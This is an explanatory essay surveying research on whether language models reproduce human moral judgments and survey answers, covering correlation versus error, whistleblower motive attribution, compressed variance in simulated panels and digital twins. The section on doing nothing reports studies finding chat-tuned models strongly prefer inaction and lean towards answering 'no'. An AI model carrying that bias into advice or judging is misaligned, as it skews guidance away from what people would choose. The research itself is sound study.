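In one of the five datasets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for each gender and age group. A single set of ratings will correlate highly with every group's ratings if the groups largely agree about which acts are bad, so this result doesn't show that the model can reproduce differences between men and women.

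Dillion and colleagues called their result an anecdote and drew no strong conclusion from it. They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that are plain in the text, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5's judgments differed from people's where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than they did. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied directly in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, arguing that moral psychology can't do without human subjects.

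### Correlation and error

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For each act, let h be the average human rating and m the model's rating, and let h̄ and m̄ be the averages of these over all the acts. The correlation is

> r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

and lies between −1 and 1. The mean absolute error measures how far apart the ratings are. It is the average size of the gap between m and h, ignoring the sign.

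Suppose people rate four acts at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale from −4 to 4, and a model rates them at −4, −2, 2 and 4. The model's ratings are exactly twice people's, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible. But they are off by 2, 1, 1 and 2 points, a mean absolute error of 1.5. The model gives the worst possible rating to the first act, which people consider only moderately bad.

Correlation doesn't measure whether model and human ratings have the same average or spread, because the formula subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread. If a model's ratings were all two points higher than the human ratings, or all twice as large, the correlation would still be 1.

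A high correlation is also easy to get when the acts range from terrible to admirable. Suppose people rate six acts at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and a model that can only tell good from bad rates the first three −2 and the rest 2. Its ratings would have a correlation of 0.93 with people's, almost as high as GPT-3.5's on the 464 acts, even though it couldn't tell murder from rudeness.

### How far off the ratings are

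Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used, predict ratings for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. They compared these predictions with the average ratings of 940 people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the experiment, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*. The correlations were again high, but in 52 of the 60 situations the models' ratings differed clearly from the human average. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, like the stretched ratings in the first example above.

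The models also used few distinct scores. Across all 60 situations, one used nine and the other used 16, whereas the human averages took 57 values. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because an average over many people almost always has decimals, and a single person answering on the same scale would also repeat a handful of numbers. Even so, a model that gives two situations the same score can't rank them, and Ohio State University reports that some of the tied situations looked very different to people.

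*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest defence. In the study, 727 Americans rated 144 scenarios from −4 to 4, half of them from the 2023 paper and half newly written, and four models rated the same scenarios. Correlations between model and human ratings ran from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The mean squared error, which averages the squared gaps between the ratings and so penalises large misses more heavily, was 1.92 for GPT-3.5, 1.37 for GPT-4o mini, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Qwen3 32B. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but the much smaller Qwen came closest to the ratings people gave.

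Dillion and colleagues point out in the same study that a gap can be statistically significant without mattering much. When they split their human raters into random halves, the two halves differed by an average of 0.23 points per scenario, and the difference was significant every time. This is a fair objection to counting the scenarios where a model differs from people, but a weaker one to measuring the size of the gaps. The square root of GPT-5's error is one point, and Qwen's is about three quarters of a point. These figures aren't quite the same measure as the average difference between the halves, but both models were probably several times further from the human average than a second group of people would be.

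They also found that GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Qwen didn't rate acts significantly higher or lower than people did overall. This test can't detect stretched ratings, because ratings that are too low for bad acts cancel out ratings that are too high for good ones. In the four-act example, the average difference between the model's ratings and people's is exactly zero.

Agreement was weaker on contested beliefs. Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to predict average answers to 36 questions about family life and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries. At the country level, the correlations were 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, Italy and Hungary, and least accurate for Japan and Greece. Different models rated the acts, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But one would expect the drop if much of the 0.97 came from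 telling good acts from bad ones, since that doesn't help much with questions on which neighbours disagree.

Error on the 144 scenarios fell with each newer GPT model, and even GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may well be closer to people's judgments on similar scenarios.

### Which details change a judgment

A dataset of mostly clear-cut acts is a weak test of whether models respond to the details that sway people in hard cases. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 papers, and had 25 people answer yes or no to each. Psychologists had written the stories to test such details, and changing a few words can change most people's answer. A causal question might be whether Billy broke a merry-go-round horse by climbing onto it without permission when Suzy was already there. The moral questions are about whether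 it was permissible to do something harmful, usually to prevent a greater harm.

Nie and colleagues sorted each set of answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", where "ambiguous" meant that between 40% and 60% said yes. GPT-4 did best, but its answers fell in the same category as people's for only 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. This is a demanding test because people were divided on 29 of the 62 moral stories, and a model matches them there only if it is also close to evenly split. When the researchers left out the ambiguous moral stories, GPT-4 scored 0.74 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

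To find out which details affected moral judgments, the researchers compared stories that included a given detail with stories that didn't. If, for example, 60% of people's answers permit a harm that would have happened anyway and 45% permit an avoidable one, the effect of inevitability is 15 percentage points. Making the same comparison with a model's answers shows whether the detail affects them as much as it affects people's.

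In stories about what caused an event, people tend to blame whoever violated a rule. In one story, for example, most people say that Billy, who violated a rule, broke the horse. GPT-4 and the first Claude model shared this tendency. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT instead picked events that were unusual but violated no rule, such as someone coming home later than normal.

The moral stories showed more differences:

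- People are more willing to permit a harm that is a side effect of saving others than one that is the means of saving them. None of the models showed a clear preference here.
- People object more when the harm involves physical force, such as pushing someone. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 did too.
- People are more likely to permit a harm when the person who causes it also saves himself. Text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more permissive when only others benefited.
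- ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were much more permissive than the other models about harm that would have happened anyway.

Nie and colleagues suggest that the difference between models and people over self-interest may be good, since a model has no life to save. They also note that people tend to favour themselves when they act but want others to be altruistic. A model trained on people's ratings of its replies may therefore learn the conduct that people want from others, which would fit the generosity of models playing the dictator in economic games.

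All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the individual results are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it can reveal disagreements that are hidden in an overall score. Nie and colleagues also read the models' explanations for a small sample of mismatches and noticed that the larger models tended to recommend doing nothing, even where acting would have saved more people.

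### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) measured this passivity directly. The first study gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In 13 dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, a moral rule conflicted with the better overall outcome. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

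People have a mild preference for inaction in moral dilemmas, which psychologists call omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the language models tested had a much stronger bias. They preferred inaction whether acting or doing nothing broke the moral rule, so they weren't simply following rules.

The models were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. On these figures, the models'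 extra altruism came from cases where the altruistic option required no change.

A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a habit of answering "no". Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call, and a model is asked either whether you should leave the call or whether you should stay on it. Answering "no" to both questions is contradictory, and with consistent answers the two rates of "yes" would add up to 100%. If the model says yes to leaving in 20% of runs and yes to staying in 50%, the rates add up to only 70%, so it leans towards "no". It also leans towards inaction, because it favours leaving in 20% of runs under the first wording and 50% under the second, an average of 35%.

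Cheung and colleagues used reversed questions of this kind in two further studies, with 474 and 491 people. The second adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The preference for inaction appeared again in both, and most of the models also leaned towards "no". On the Reddit dilemmas, 404 Media reports that the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

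*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that reversing a question doesn't fully explain such a gap. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, "yes" is the approving answer and usually comes first, so a model's preference for "no" could come from the word, its position or the verdict it expresses. Huang varied these separately in 1.35 million trials with ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models and twenty dilemmas. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models favoured one verdict but looked nearly unbiased on reversed questions, presumably because the effects of word or position cancelled out that preference.

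Huang also had models state their decisions in free text, which a second model turned into verdicts. Models from two families agreed on 99.3% of these transcriptions, and the resulting verdicts correlated well with ratings on a graded scale (median r = 0.87). This suggests that models often have a fairly stable answer that the yes-or-no format distorts, though that answer may still differ from the human one.

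Not all models prefer inaction, either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each, asking whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from a larger group of people to a smaller one. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. When saving the group meant pushing a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini answered yes 40.1% of the time. A correction for inaction that worked for one of these models would therefore make the other worse.

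Cheung and colleagues' last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause of the biases. The version tuned for chat showed both biases strongly. The version with only the first stage of training did not, and neither did Centaur, which was trained on human experiments and had failed to reproduce human play in the money request game. The studies of economic games lacked this kind of comparison before and after tuning. Because the versions share the same first stage of training, the result is good evidence that tuning for chat produced the biases in Llama. It is reasonable to guess that tuning did the same in GPT-4o and Claude, but outside researchers can't test those models before tuning.

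Two other results are consistent with this. In *MoCa*, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, matched people's judgments on 20% of the moral stories, compared with 32% for its predecessor. The newer model did slightly better on the causal stories. The margins of error are about eight points, so the drop on the moral stories is suggestive at most. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study of human behaviour in general. The researchers recommend using untuned models or ones trained specifically for simulation.

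An untuned model wouldn't necessarily match people on these dilemmas. People somewhat prefer inaction, so a model with no such preference would err in the opposite direction, by favoring inaction less than people do.

Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's replies isn't enough to catch these biases. A rater who sees one reply to one wording can't know that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been reversed. People also rate models' moral advice slightly above an expert ethicist's, so their approval is a poor test for these biases. To find such contradictions, researchers have to ask the model the same question in several forms.

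### The same verdict with different motives

A model can also agree with people about who is a good person but disagree about why that person acted. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about a whistleblower. Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In four versions of the story, Dr Bauer either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper.

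Brotzeller and colleagues had already collected human answers to this story. One sample of 125 people read it as something that had just happened in their own team, and another sample of 742 read it as something they had heard about some time afterwards. Each person saw one version and rated Dr Bauer on 16 character traits and 12 possible motives, using a six-point scale. The motives fell into four groups: duty, helping others, self-interest, and competition, here meaning wanting to harm a colleague.

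Wu and Dreher gave the same task to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. They collected 200 answers from each model for every version of the story under each of the two framings, or 8,000 in all. Each prompt gave the model a persona with an age, a gender and possibly student status, drawn to resemble the matching human sample.

If we look only at character ratings, the models did well. Across the four versions, their average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the first human sample and at 0.75 to 0.94 with those of the second. But a correlation over four points can be high even when a model gets something important wrong. Llama's was 0.92 in the first comparison, although it rated Dr Bauer's character at 4.09 for staying silent and 4.08 for going to the newspaper. A researcher relying on Llama would have wrongly concluded that going to the press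 instead of staying silent makes no difference to how people judge someone's character.

The table shows how the ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud to anyone rather than staying silent, using the first framing.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
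| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Competition | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought better of Dr Bauer for reporting the fraud than for staying silent. They saw a strong sense of duty in the report and suspected more hostility towards the colleague, but they saw no greater wish to help others. All five models rated the wish to help higher for reporting than for silence, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a scale whose ends are five points apart. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in people's ratings runs from −0.50 to 0.48, so even Llama's small increase lies outside it. Three of the models also rated hostility lower for reporting than for silence.

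Averaged over all versions, the models rated the whistleblower's wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did, competition 1.07 points lower and self-interest 0.91 points lower. Rescaling would correct the stretched ratings in the four-act example, but it can't correct these differences. No rescaling can turn a model's two-point rise into no change and also keep the rise in character ratings that people and models share.

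Perceived motives were also linked to character ratings differently in people and models. Among people, each extra point of perceived competition was associated with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, holding the other motives constant. In four of the five models, the link was significantly weaker, and in some it was close to zero. This part of the evidence is less secure because the models gave many answers at the top of the scale, which can weaken such links artificially. Gemini, for example, gave the maximum on all the duty questions every time Dr Bauer reported to the hospital or the regulator. The result for GPT-4o was significant in only 59% of random subsamples the same size as the human sample. Motives and character were also rated in the same set of answers, so people and models may not have judged the motive first.

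Wu and Dreher also compared responses to the two framings. People who had only heard about the events rated Dr Bauer's duty about a third of a point lower than people who read about them as a recent event in their own team. The models' ratings differed by less than a tenth of a point between the framings. However, the two human samples came from different places and differed in average age by almost 16 years, so the framing may not have caused the human difference. Changing a persona's age by the same amount moved the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10.

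The study covers a single story, and Wu and Dreher didn't register their analyses in advance. They also can't say why the models read the story so charitably. Post-training is one possible cause, since a model that learns to be polite might also learn to assume good intentions. People may also have seen silence as a way of helping Dr Schmitt, so that neither choice looked more helpful overall. Still, the main finding rests on large differences that appeared in all five models, each from a different developer or model line.

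A judge model's charitable reading of motives could matter even if its final verdict is right. Suppose a user asks why a colleague went to the newspaper, and one reply mentions a possible grudge while the other mentions only concern for patients. A judge that saw no hostility in the story would probably prefer the second reply, but many people might find the first more realistic.

### Whether a correct ranking is enough

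Defenders of simulated participants can accept most of these findings and still argue that many uses only require models to rank acts in the right order. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues recommended using models to try out early ideas and pilot questions, while collecting the actual data from people. A researcher who wants ten acts that range from trivial to appalling can choose them just as well from ratings that are too extreme as from accurate ones. The 2026 study also reports that models can predict which scenarios will confuse people, which helps researchers screen scenarios before paying participants to read them.

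The same argument applies to preference data. A judge model that compares two replies only has to pick the better one, without estimating how much better it is. Doubling every rating leaves every comparison unchanged, so the model with an error of 1.5 points in the four-act example would pick the same winner as people in all six pairs. A judge with badly stretched ratings will still choose correctly when one reply helps a user hurt someone and the other declines.

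A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still put similarly rated acts in the wrong order. Suppose people rate four acts at −3, −2.8, 2.8 and 3, and a model rates them at −2.8, −3, 3 and 2.8. The correlation is 0.998 and the mean absolute error is only 0.2 points, yet the model reverses the order within both the bad pair and the good pair. Both measures look excellent because the model separates the bad acts from the good ones, which is easy.

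The correlation of 0.95 allows a fair number of such mistakes. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, a model with that correlation would order about 90% of randomly chosen pairs as people do, and the other 10% would mostly be pairs with similar ratings. A judge's error rate on real preference data could be considerably higher, because two replies to the same question from the same model usually have more in common than two random acts from a list that includes both stealing a parking space and saving a life.

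Ties add to the problem. If a model uses only nine scores for 60 situations, as one model in Grizzard and colleagues' experiment did, at least 171 of the 1,770 possible pairs must be tied, which is also about 10%. A judge model that has to choose between tied options will do so for some other reason. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that such reasons can be trivial. When they gave models two options in a moral dilemma, the choices depended on how they presented the options, and even on whether the labels were "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". A developer can cancel some of this effect by asking each question in both orders, which doubles the number of queries. That makes the errors less systematic, but gives the judge no information about which reply people would prefer.

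Ranking also falls short when a single reply contains both something good and something bad. Suppose people rate a lie at −1 and saving a friend's job at +2, and a model rates them at −3 and +2.5. Both rank the lie below the good deed. If ratings added up, which is a simplification, people would approve of lying to save the job (+1) and the model would disapprove (−0.5). The answer depends on the size of the ratings, which the ranking argument leaves out. Grizzard and colleagues found errors in the same directions as in this example, with bad acts rated too low and good ones too high. Whether the model's total is too low or too high depends on which error is larger.

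Existing studies of trade-offs give little reason to assume that these errors cancel out. GPT-3.5's errors in 2023, about disloyal coaches and killing in war, involved conflicts between two values. The biases that Cheung and colleagues found also appeared in dilemmas. In *MoCa*, the models gave no clear weight to the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, which people use to settle many of these conflicts. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that they mostly shared the direction of people's preferences but followed them more rigidly. Oh and Demberg's results cast some doubt on such findings, since the layout of the options can influence the choice. If the rigidity is real, a model used as a judge would get the easy trade-offs right but overrule people when most of them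 think a lesser consideration should win.

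## Whether simulated people disagree as real people do

Simulated people usually disagree less than real people do. On many questions, nearly all of them pick the same answer. When they differ, they tend to split by party or other group more sharply than real people do. Giving a model hundreds of facts about a real person makes it only slightly better at predicting that person's answers.

On contested moral questions, a developer often most needs to know how opinion is divided. If 55% of people prefer one reply and 45% prefer the other, a unanimous simulation makes a close question look settled, and a reward model trained on its labels can't learn that it was close. Models also do worst on these questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how people and models allocate donor kidneys, reports that models can appear to agree with people in clear cases while diverging sharply in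 contested ones.

A simulation can produce too little variation overall, exaggerate the differences between groups, or reproduce the real mix of answers but assign them to the wrong people. It can have one of these faults without the others, so researchers have to measure each one separately.

### Measuring the spread

Compression means that simulated answers vary less than the human answers they stand for. One way to measure it is to divide one variance by the other:

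> R = variance of the simulated answers / variance of the human answers

The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If R is 1, the two sets of answers are equally spread out, and if R is 0, every simulated person gave the same answer.

R doesn't show whether the answers are in the right place. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, and this is the same for 0.82 and 0.18. A simulation in which 18% of people objected to the snow shovel price rise, rather than the real 82%, would therefore have a perfect R of 1. To catch this, researchers also need a distance between the two distributions, such as the total variation distance:

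> D = ½ Σ |hₖ − sₖ|

Here hₖ is the share of real people who choose answer k, and sₖ is the share of simulated people who do. D is the share of simulated people who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. With only two answers, D is the difference between the two "yes" shares. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses this difference for moral dilemmas. It prompts the model once for every human judgment and compares how often people and the model call the act acceptable.

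A question about abortion shows why both measures are useful. It comes from Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), part of a larger study by the American polling organisation. For R, the four answers are scored from 1 to 4.

| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all | R | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
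| US adults | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% | 0.50 | 21 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 32% | 49% | 4% | 0.72 | 20 points |

Opus's simulated respondents give almost the same average answer as real people (2.24, compared with 2.27) and show the same majority in favour of legal abortion. But their answers have half the human variance, because more of them fall in the middle of the scale and fewer at either end, with none supporting a ban in all cases. GPT-5.1 preserves more of the human spread, but a majority of its simulated respondents oppose legal abortion. The two models' answers are about equally far from the public's.

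### Unanimous answers

In some early simulations, R was zero. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tried to rerun 14 psychology studies on text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that produced the correlation of 0.95 with human moral ratings. They ran each study about 1,000 times at temperature one, which lets answers vary. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which made the planned statistical tests impossible. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers a matter of opinion as if it had a correct answer.

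One of the six was about the trolley problem. In all 1,030 runs, the model answered that it was impermissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. In Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated the same studies with people, 17% of 6,842 participants called it permissible. Park and colleagues then gave the model random combinations of age, race, religion and education, and it gave the same answer in all 982 of these runs. The later o1-mini had an approval rate of 40%, more than twice the human share.

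Some of the model's unanimous answers depended on the order of the options. When the prompt asked for its politics, 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative". With the options in reverse order, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal". In both cases, this was the last option in the list. The same thing happened with a question about a company chairman whose decision did some good as a side effect. The model said he deserved "a lot of praise" in more than 99% of runs, and "no praise" in 96% of runs once the order was reversed. Six of the nine unanimous answers stayed the same when the order changed, including the one about pushing the man.

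A developer who took agreement between repeated runs as a sign of confidence would have been badly misled by the other three.

### Pew's simulated panel

Text-davinci-003 is obsolete, and it received little or no information about the people it simulated. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports a test with newer models and much more detailed personas. Pew made digital twins of members of its American Trends Panel, a randomly selected sample of US adults, and had the twins take three surveys, from January, March and April 2026, that the members had just taken. Each survey used twins of between 3,398 and 6,700 people.

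Each twin's prompt contained the person's demographic details, voting history and answers to 71 other items from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. Pew Research Center also had GPT-5.1 play a social scientist and write a short commentary on what these facts suggested about the person. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered as the twin, one question at a time, with its previous answers added to the prompt. GPT-5.1 also answered as the twins in this way, but only for the January survey.

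Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages from Opus were off by an average of 12 points. On about 28% of the questions, the average error was more than 15 points. The most striking example of compression is a question about who benefits more from trade between the United States and China. According to Pew Research Center, 98% of the simulated Americans said China, compared with 42% of real Americans. Of the real Americans, 10% said the United States, 24% said both benefit equally and 19% weren't sure. If we count the answers as "China" or "not China", R is only 0.08.

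On 47% of the questions, Opus's twins also left at least one option unchosen, which never happened in the human surveys. When a question offered "not sure", people chose it about four times as often as the twins did. This could matter a good deal for moral questions, since it is useful for a developer to know that a person can't decide between two replies, and a forced choice hides this.

Most of the questions were about politics rather than morals, but several asked for a value judgment:

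- 86% of simulated Democrats said that billionaires are bad for the country, compared with 45% of real ones. (Pew counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.)
- 17% of simulated adults found it acceptable for immigration officers to wear face coverings, compared with 38% of real ones.
- 38% of real Republicans said that Republicans in Congress have an obligation to support Trump's policies. The figure was 19% for Opus and 73% for GPT-5.1.
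- When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump, 92% of the twins chose one of the two middle answers. Only 43% of real people did, and 40% said "not at all well", an answer that 3% of the twins gave. R is about a third.

Models did well on some of the value questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the January questions on which a model's average error was five points or less. These include whether abortion should be easier or harder to obtain locally, whether the country should suspend asylum applications, and whether police should be allowed to search anyone who fits the general description of a suspect. However, the twins' prompts already contained the person's views on topics such as transgender athletes and whether belief in God is necessary for being moral. That information makes it easier to predict answers to other questions that divide people along the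 same lines.

GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than Opus on the January survey, with an average error of 13.3 points rather than 11.4. It tended to overuse the ends of a scale, whereas Opus overused the middle. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 88% of GPT-5.1's twins and 46% of Opus's. All of GPT-5.1's twins were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 69% of real Americans and 70% of Opus's twins. But on whether most big problems have clear solutions, GPT-5.1 was within a point of the real 56%, while Opus was 31 points too low. Pew found no topic on which one model was reliably better, so a developer couldn't pick the right model for moral questions in advance.

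Pew ran both models with little reasoning before each answer, and says that newer models or better methods might reduce the errors. Changing the form of the question seems to help. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a similar experiment with 996 Americans. Simulating them one by one with demographic personas produced about three times the error of asking the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Adding transcripts of interviews with the real participants halved the loss of variance, but the results were still worse than asking for percentages directly. Asking each persona for the probability of every option, instead of a single answer, reduced the error by 35% to 48%. A plausible explanation is that a persona with a 70% chance of saying "unfair" is no longer counted as a definite "unfair".

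Even then, no method was as accurate as a second sample of people. Prolific's business is recruiting human participants, and Pew surveys people, so neither is neutral, but their findings agree with those of the academic studies.

### Groups that differ too much

R and D can both be perfect when a simulation is little more than a set of stereotypes. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats approve of some policy. Half the country approves, so the variance in approval is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Of this, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 is variance within the parties, and 0.2² = 0.04 is variance between them, since each party is 20 points from the average. Most of the disagreement is therefore among people of the same party.

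If every simulated Republican approves and no simulated Democrat does, half the simulated country still approves, so R is 1 and D is 0. But the variance within each party is zero, and the entire variance of 0.25 is between the parties.

The Pew twins had a milder form of this fault. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that 88% of simulated Republicans and 7% of simulated Democrats approved of Trump's performance, a gap of 81 points. The real figures in January 2026 were 72% and 6%, a gap of 66 points. On other questions, an opinion that was common in a group became almost universal among its twins. Of the simulated Republicans, 95% viewed Israel favourably (58% in reality), and 97% of simulated Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup (43% in reality).

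National figures partly hide such errors. Opus's average error was 12.4 points for all adults, but 16.1 for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats. The error can be larger for both parties than for the country as a whole only if some of the parties' errors cancel out when Pew combines the two groups.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied variation within groups using free-text answers rather than multiple choice. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models personas from 16 American groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, and collected 100 answers for each group and question. They compared these with answers from 3,200 people. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers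 into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three.

When asked what it is like to be non-binary in America, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. Human participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they". Even at a temperature of 1.4, when GPT-4 began to write nonsense, its answers varied less in meaning than people's.

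Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to what members wrote about themselves. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, it explained its views on immigration by saying that it couldn't see the crowds at the border, which sounds like a sighted person's idea of how a blind person thinks. The models' answers for Black personas were often closer to those of real Black people when the prompt used a name that suggests an identity, such as "Darnell Pierre", instead of a label such as "Black man".

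They found no such effect when the task was rating a message's toxicity or rephrasing something positively. Identity made little difference to how people or models answered in those tasks. A judge model's work is closer to these tasks than to writing an essay about one's identity, so the problem may be smaller for some kinds of preference data.

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on next-word prediction, which they say rewards a model for the likelier text and so erases rarer views. I​t isn't clear that this is right. Suppose 17% of writers approve of an act and the model gives approval a probability of q. Its average penalty in training is

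> −0.17 log q − 0.83 log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is exactly 0.17. A model that ignored the minority would incur a huge penalty every time a minority view came up. Post-training seems a likelier cause, as it was for the bias towards inaction in Llama. But one of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, had learned from examples without any moralising and still gave flatter answers than people, so training a model to be harmless can't be the whole explanation.

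### Predicting one person's answers

A simulation that matches every group's distribution of answers may still be wrong about most individuals, and methods that are good at one task can be bad at the other. In the example with the two parties, a model that always predicts the majority view of a person's party is right about 70% of people, while a model that reproduces the true split within each party but assigns views to individuals at random is right about only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Scoring a simulation on individual accuracy therefore rewards compressing the disagreement within each party. Similarly, in the Prolific study, the worst method for reproducing the distribution was among the best at naming the most popular answer.

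The most encouraging result for individuals comes from Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues, who made digital twins of 1,052 Americans from interviews. The interviews lasted two hours, according to PYMNTS's *The End of Focus Groups?*. Brodsky reports in *Meet your AI twin* that the twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with 85% accuracy. The twins' results correlated with people's at 0.80 on personality tests and 0.66 on economic games, and the dictator game was among the tasks where the twins did worst.

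*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less favourable results. The researchers used people who had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They made a digital twin of each person by putting all of that person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt, then gave both the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes in total. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20. Gupta (2026) covered the study for Science News in September, in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

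These figures measure different things. Joon Sung Park's team calculated the 85% by dividing the twins' accuracy by the accuracy with which people matched their own answers two weeks later, because people don't always answer a survey the same way twice. The 85% is therefore not the share of answers that the twins got right. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset that Peng and colleagues used, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. Twins built from the same data were 72% accurate, so their relative accuracy was 88% (72 / 81.72).

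Dividing by people's consistency is reasonable, since a twin can't be expected to predict a change of mind. But the result no longer sounds impressive once we know how well a model does without any information about the person, which Peng and colleagues measured. They scored each answer as 1 minus the error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

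| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no personal information, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 over giving it only demographic facts. If people repeated their answers to the new questions as reliably as they did in the earlier dataset, the full twins would have a relative accuracy of 92%, compared with 90% for a model given no personal information and 77% for random answers. The General Social Survey would have different baselines, so this doesn't show that the interviews were useless, but the 85% figure means little without those baselines.

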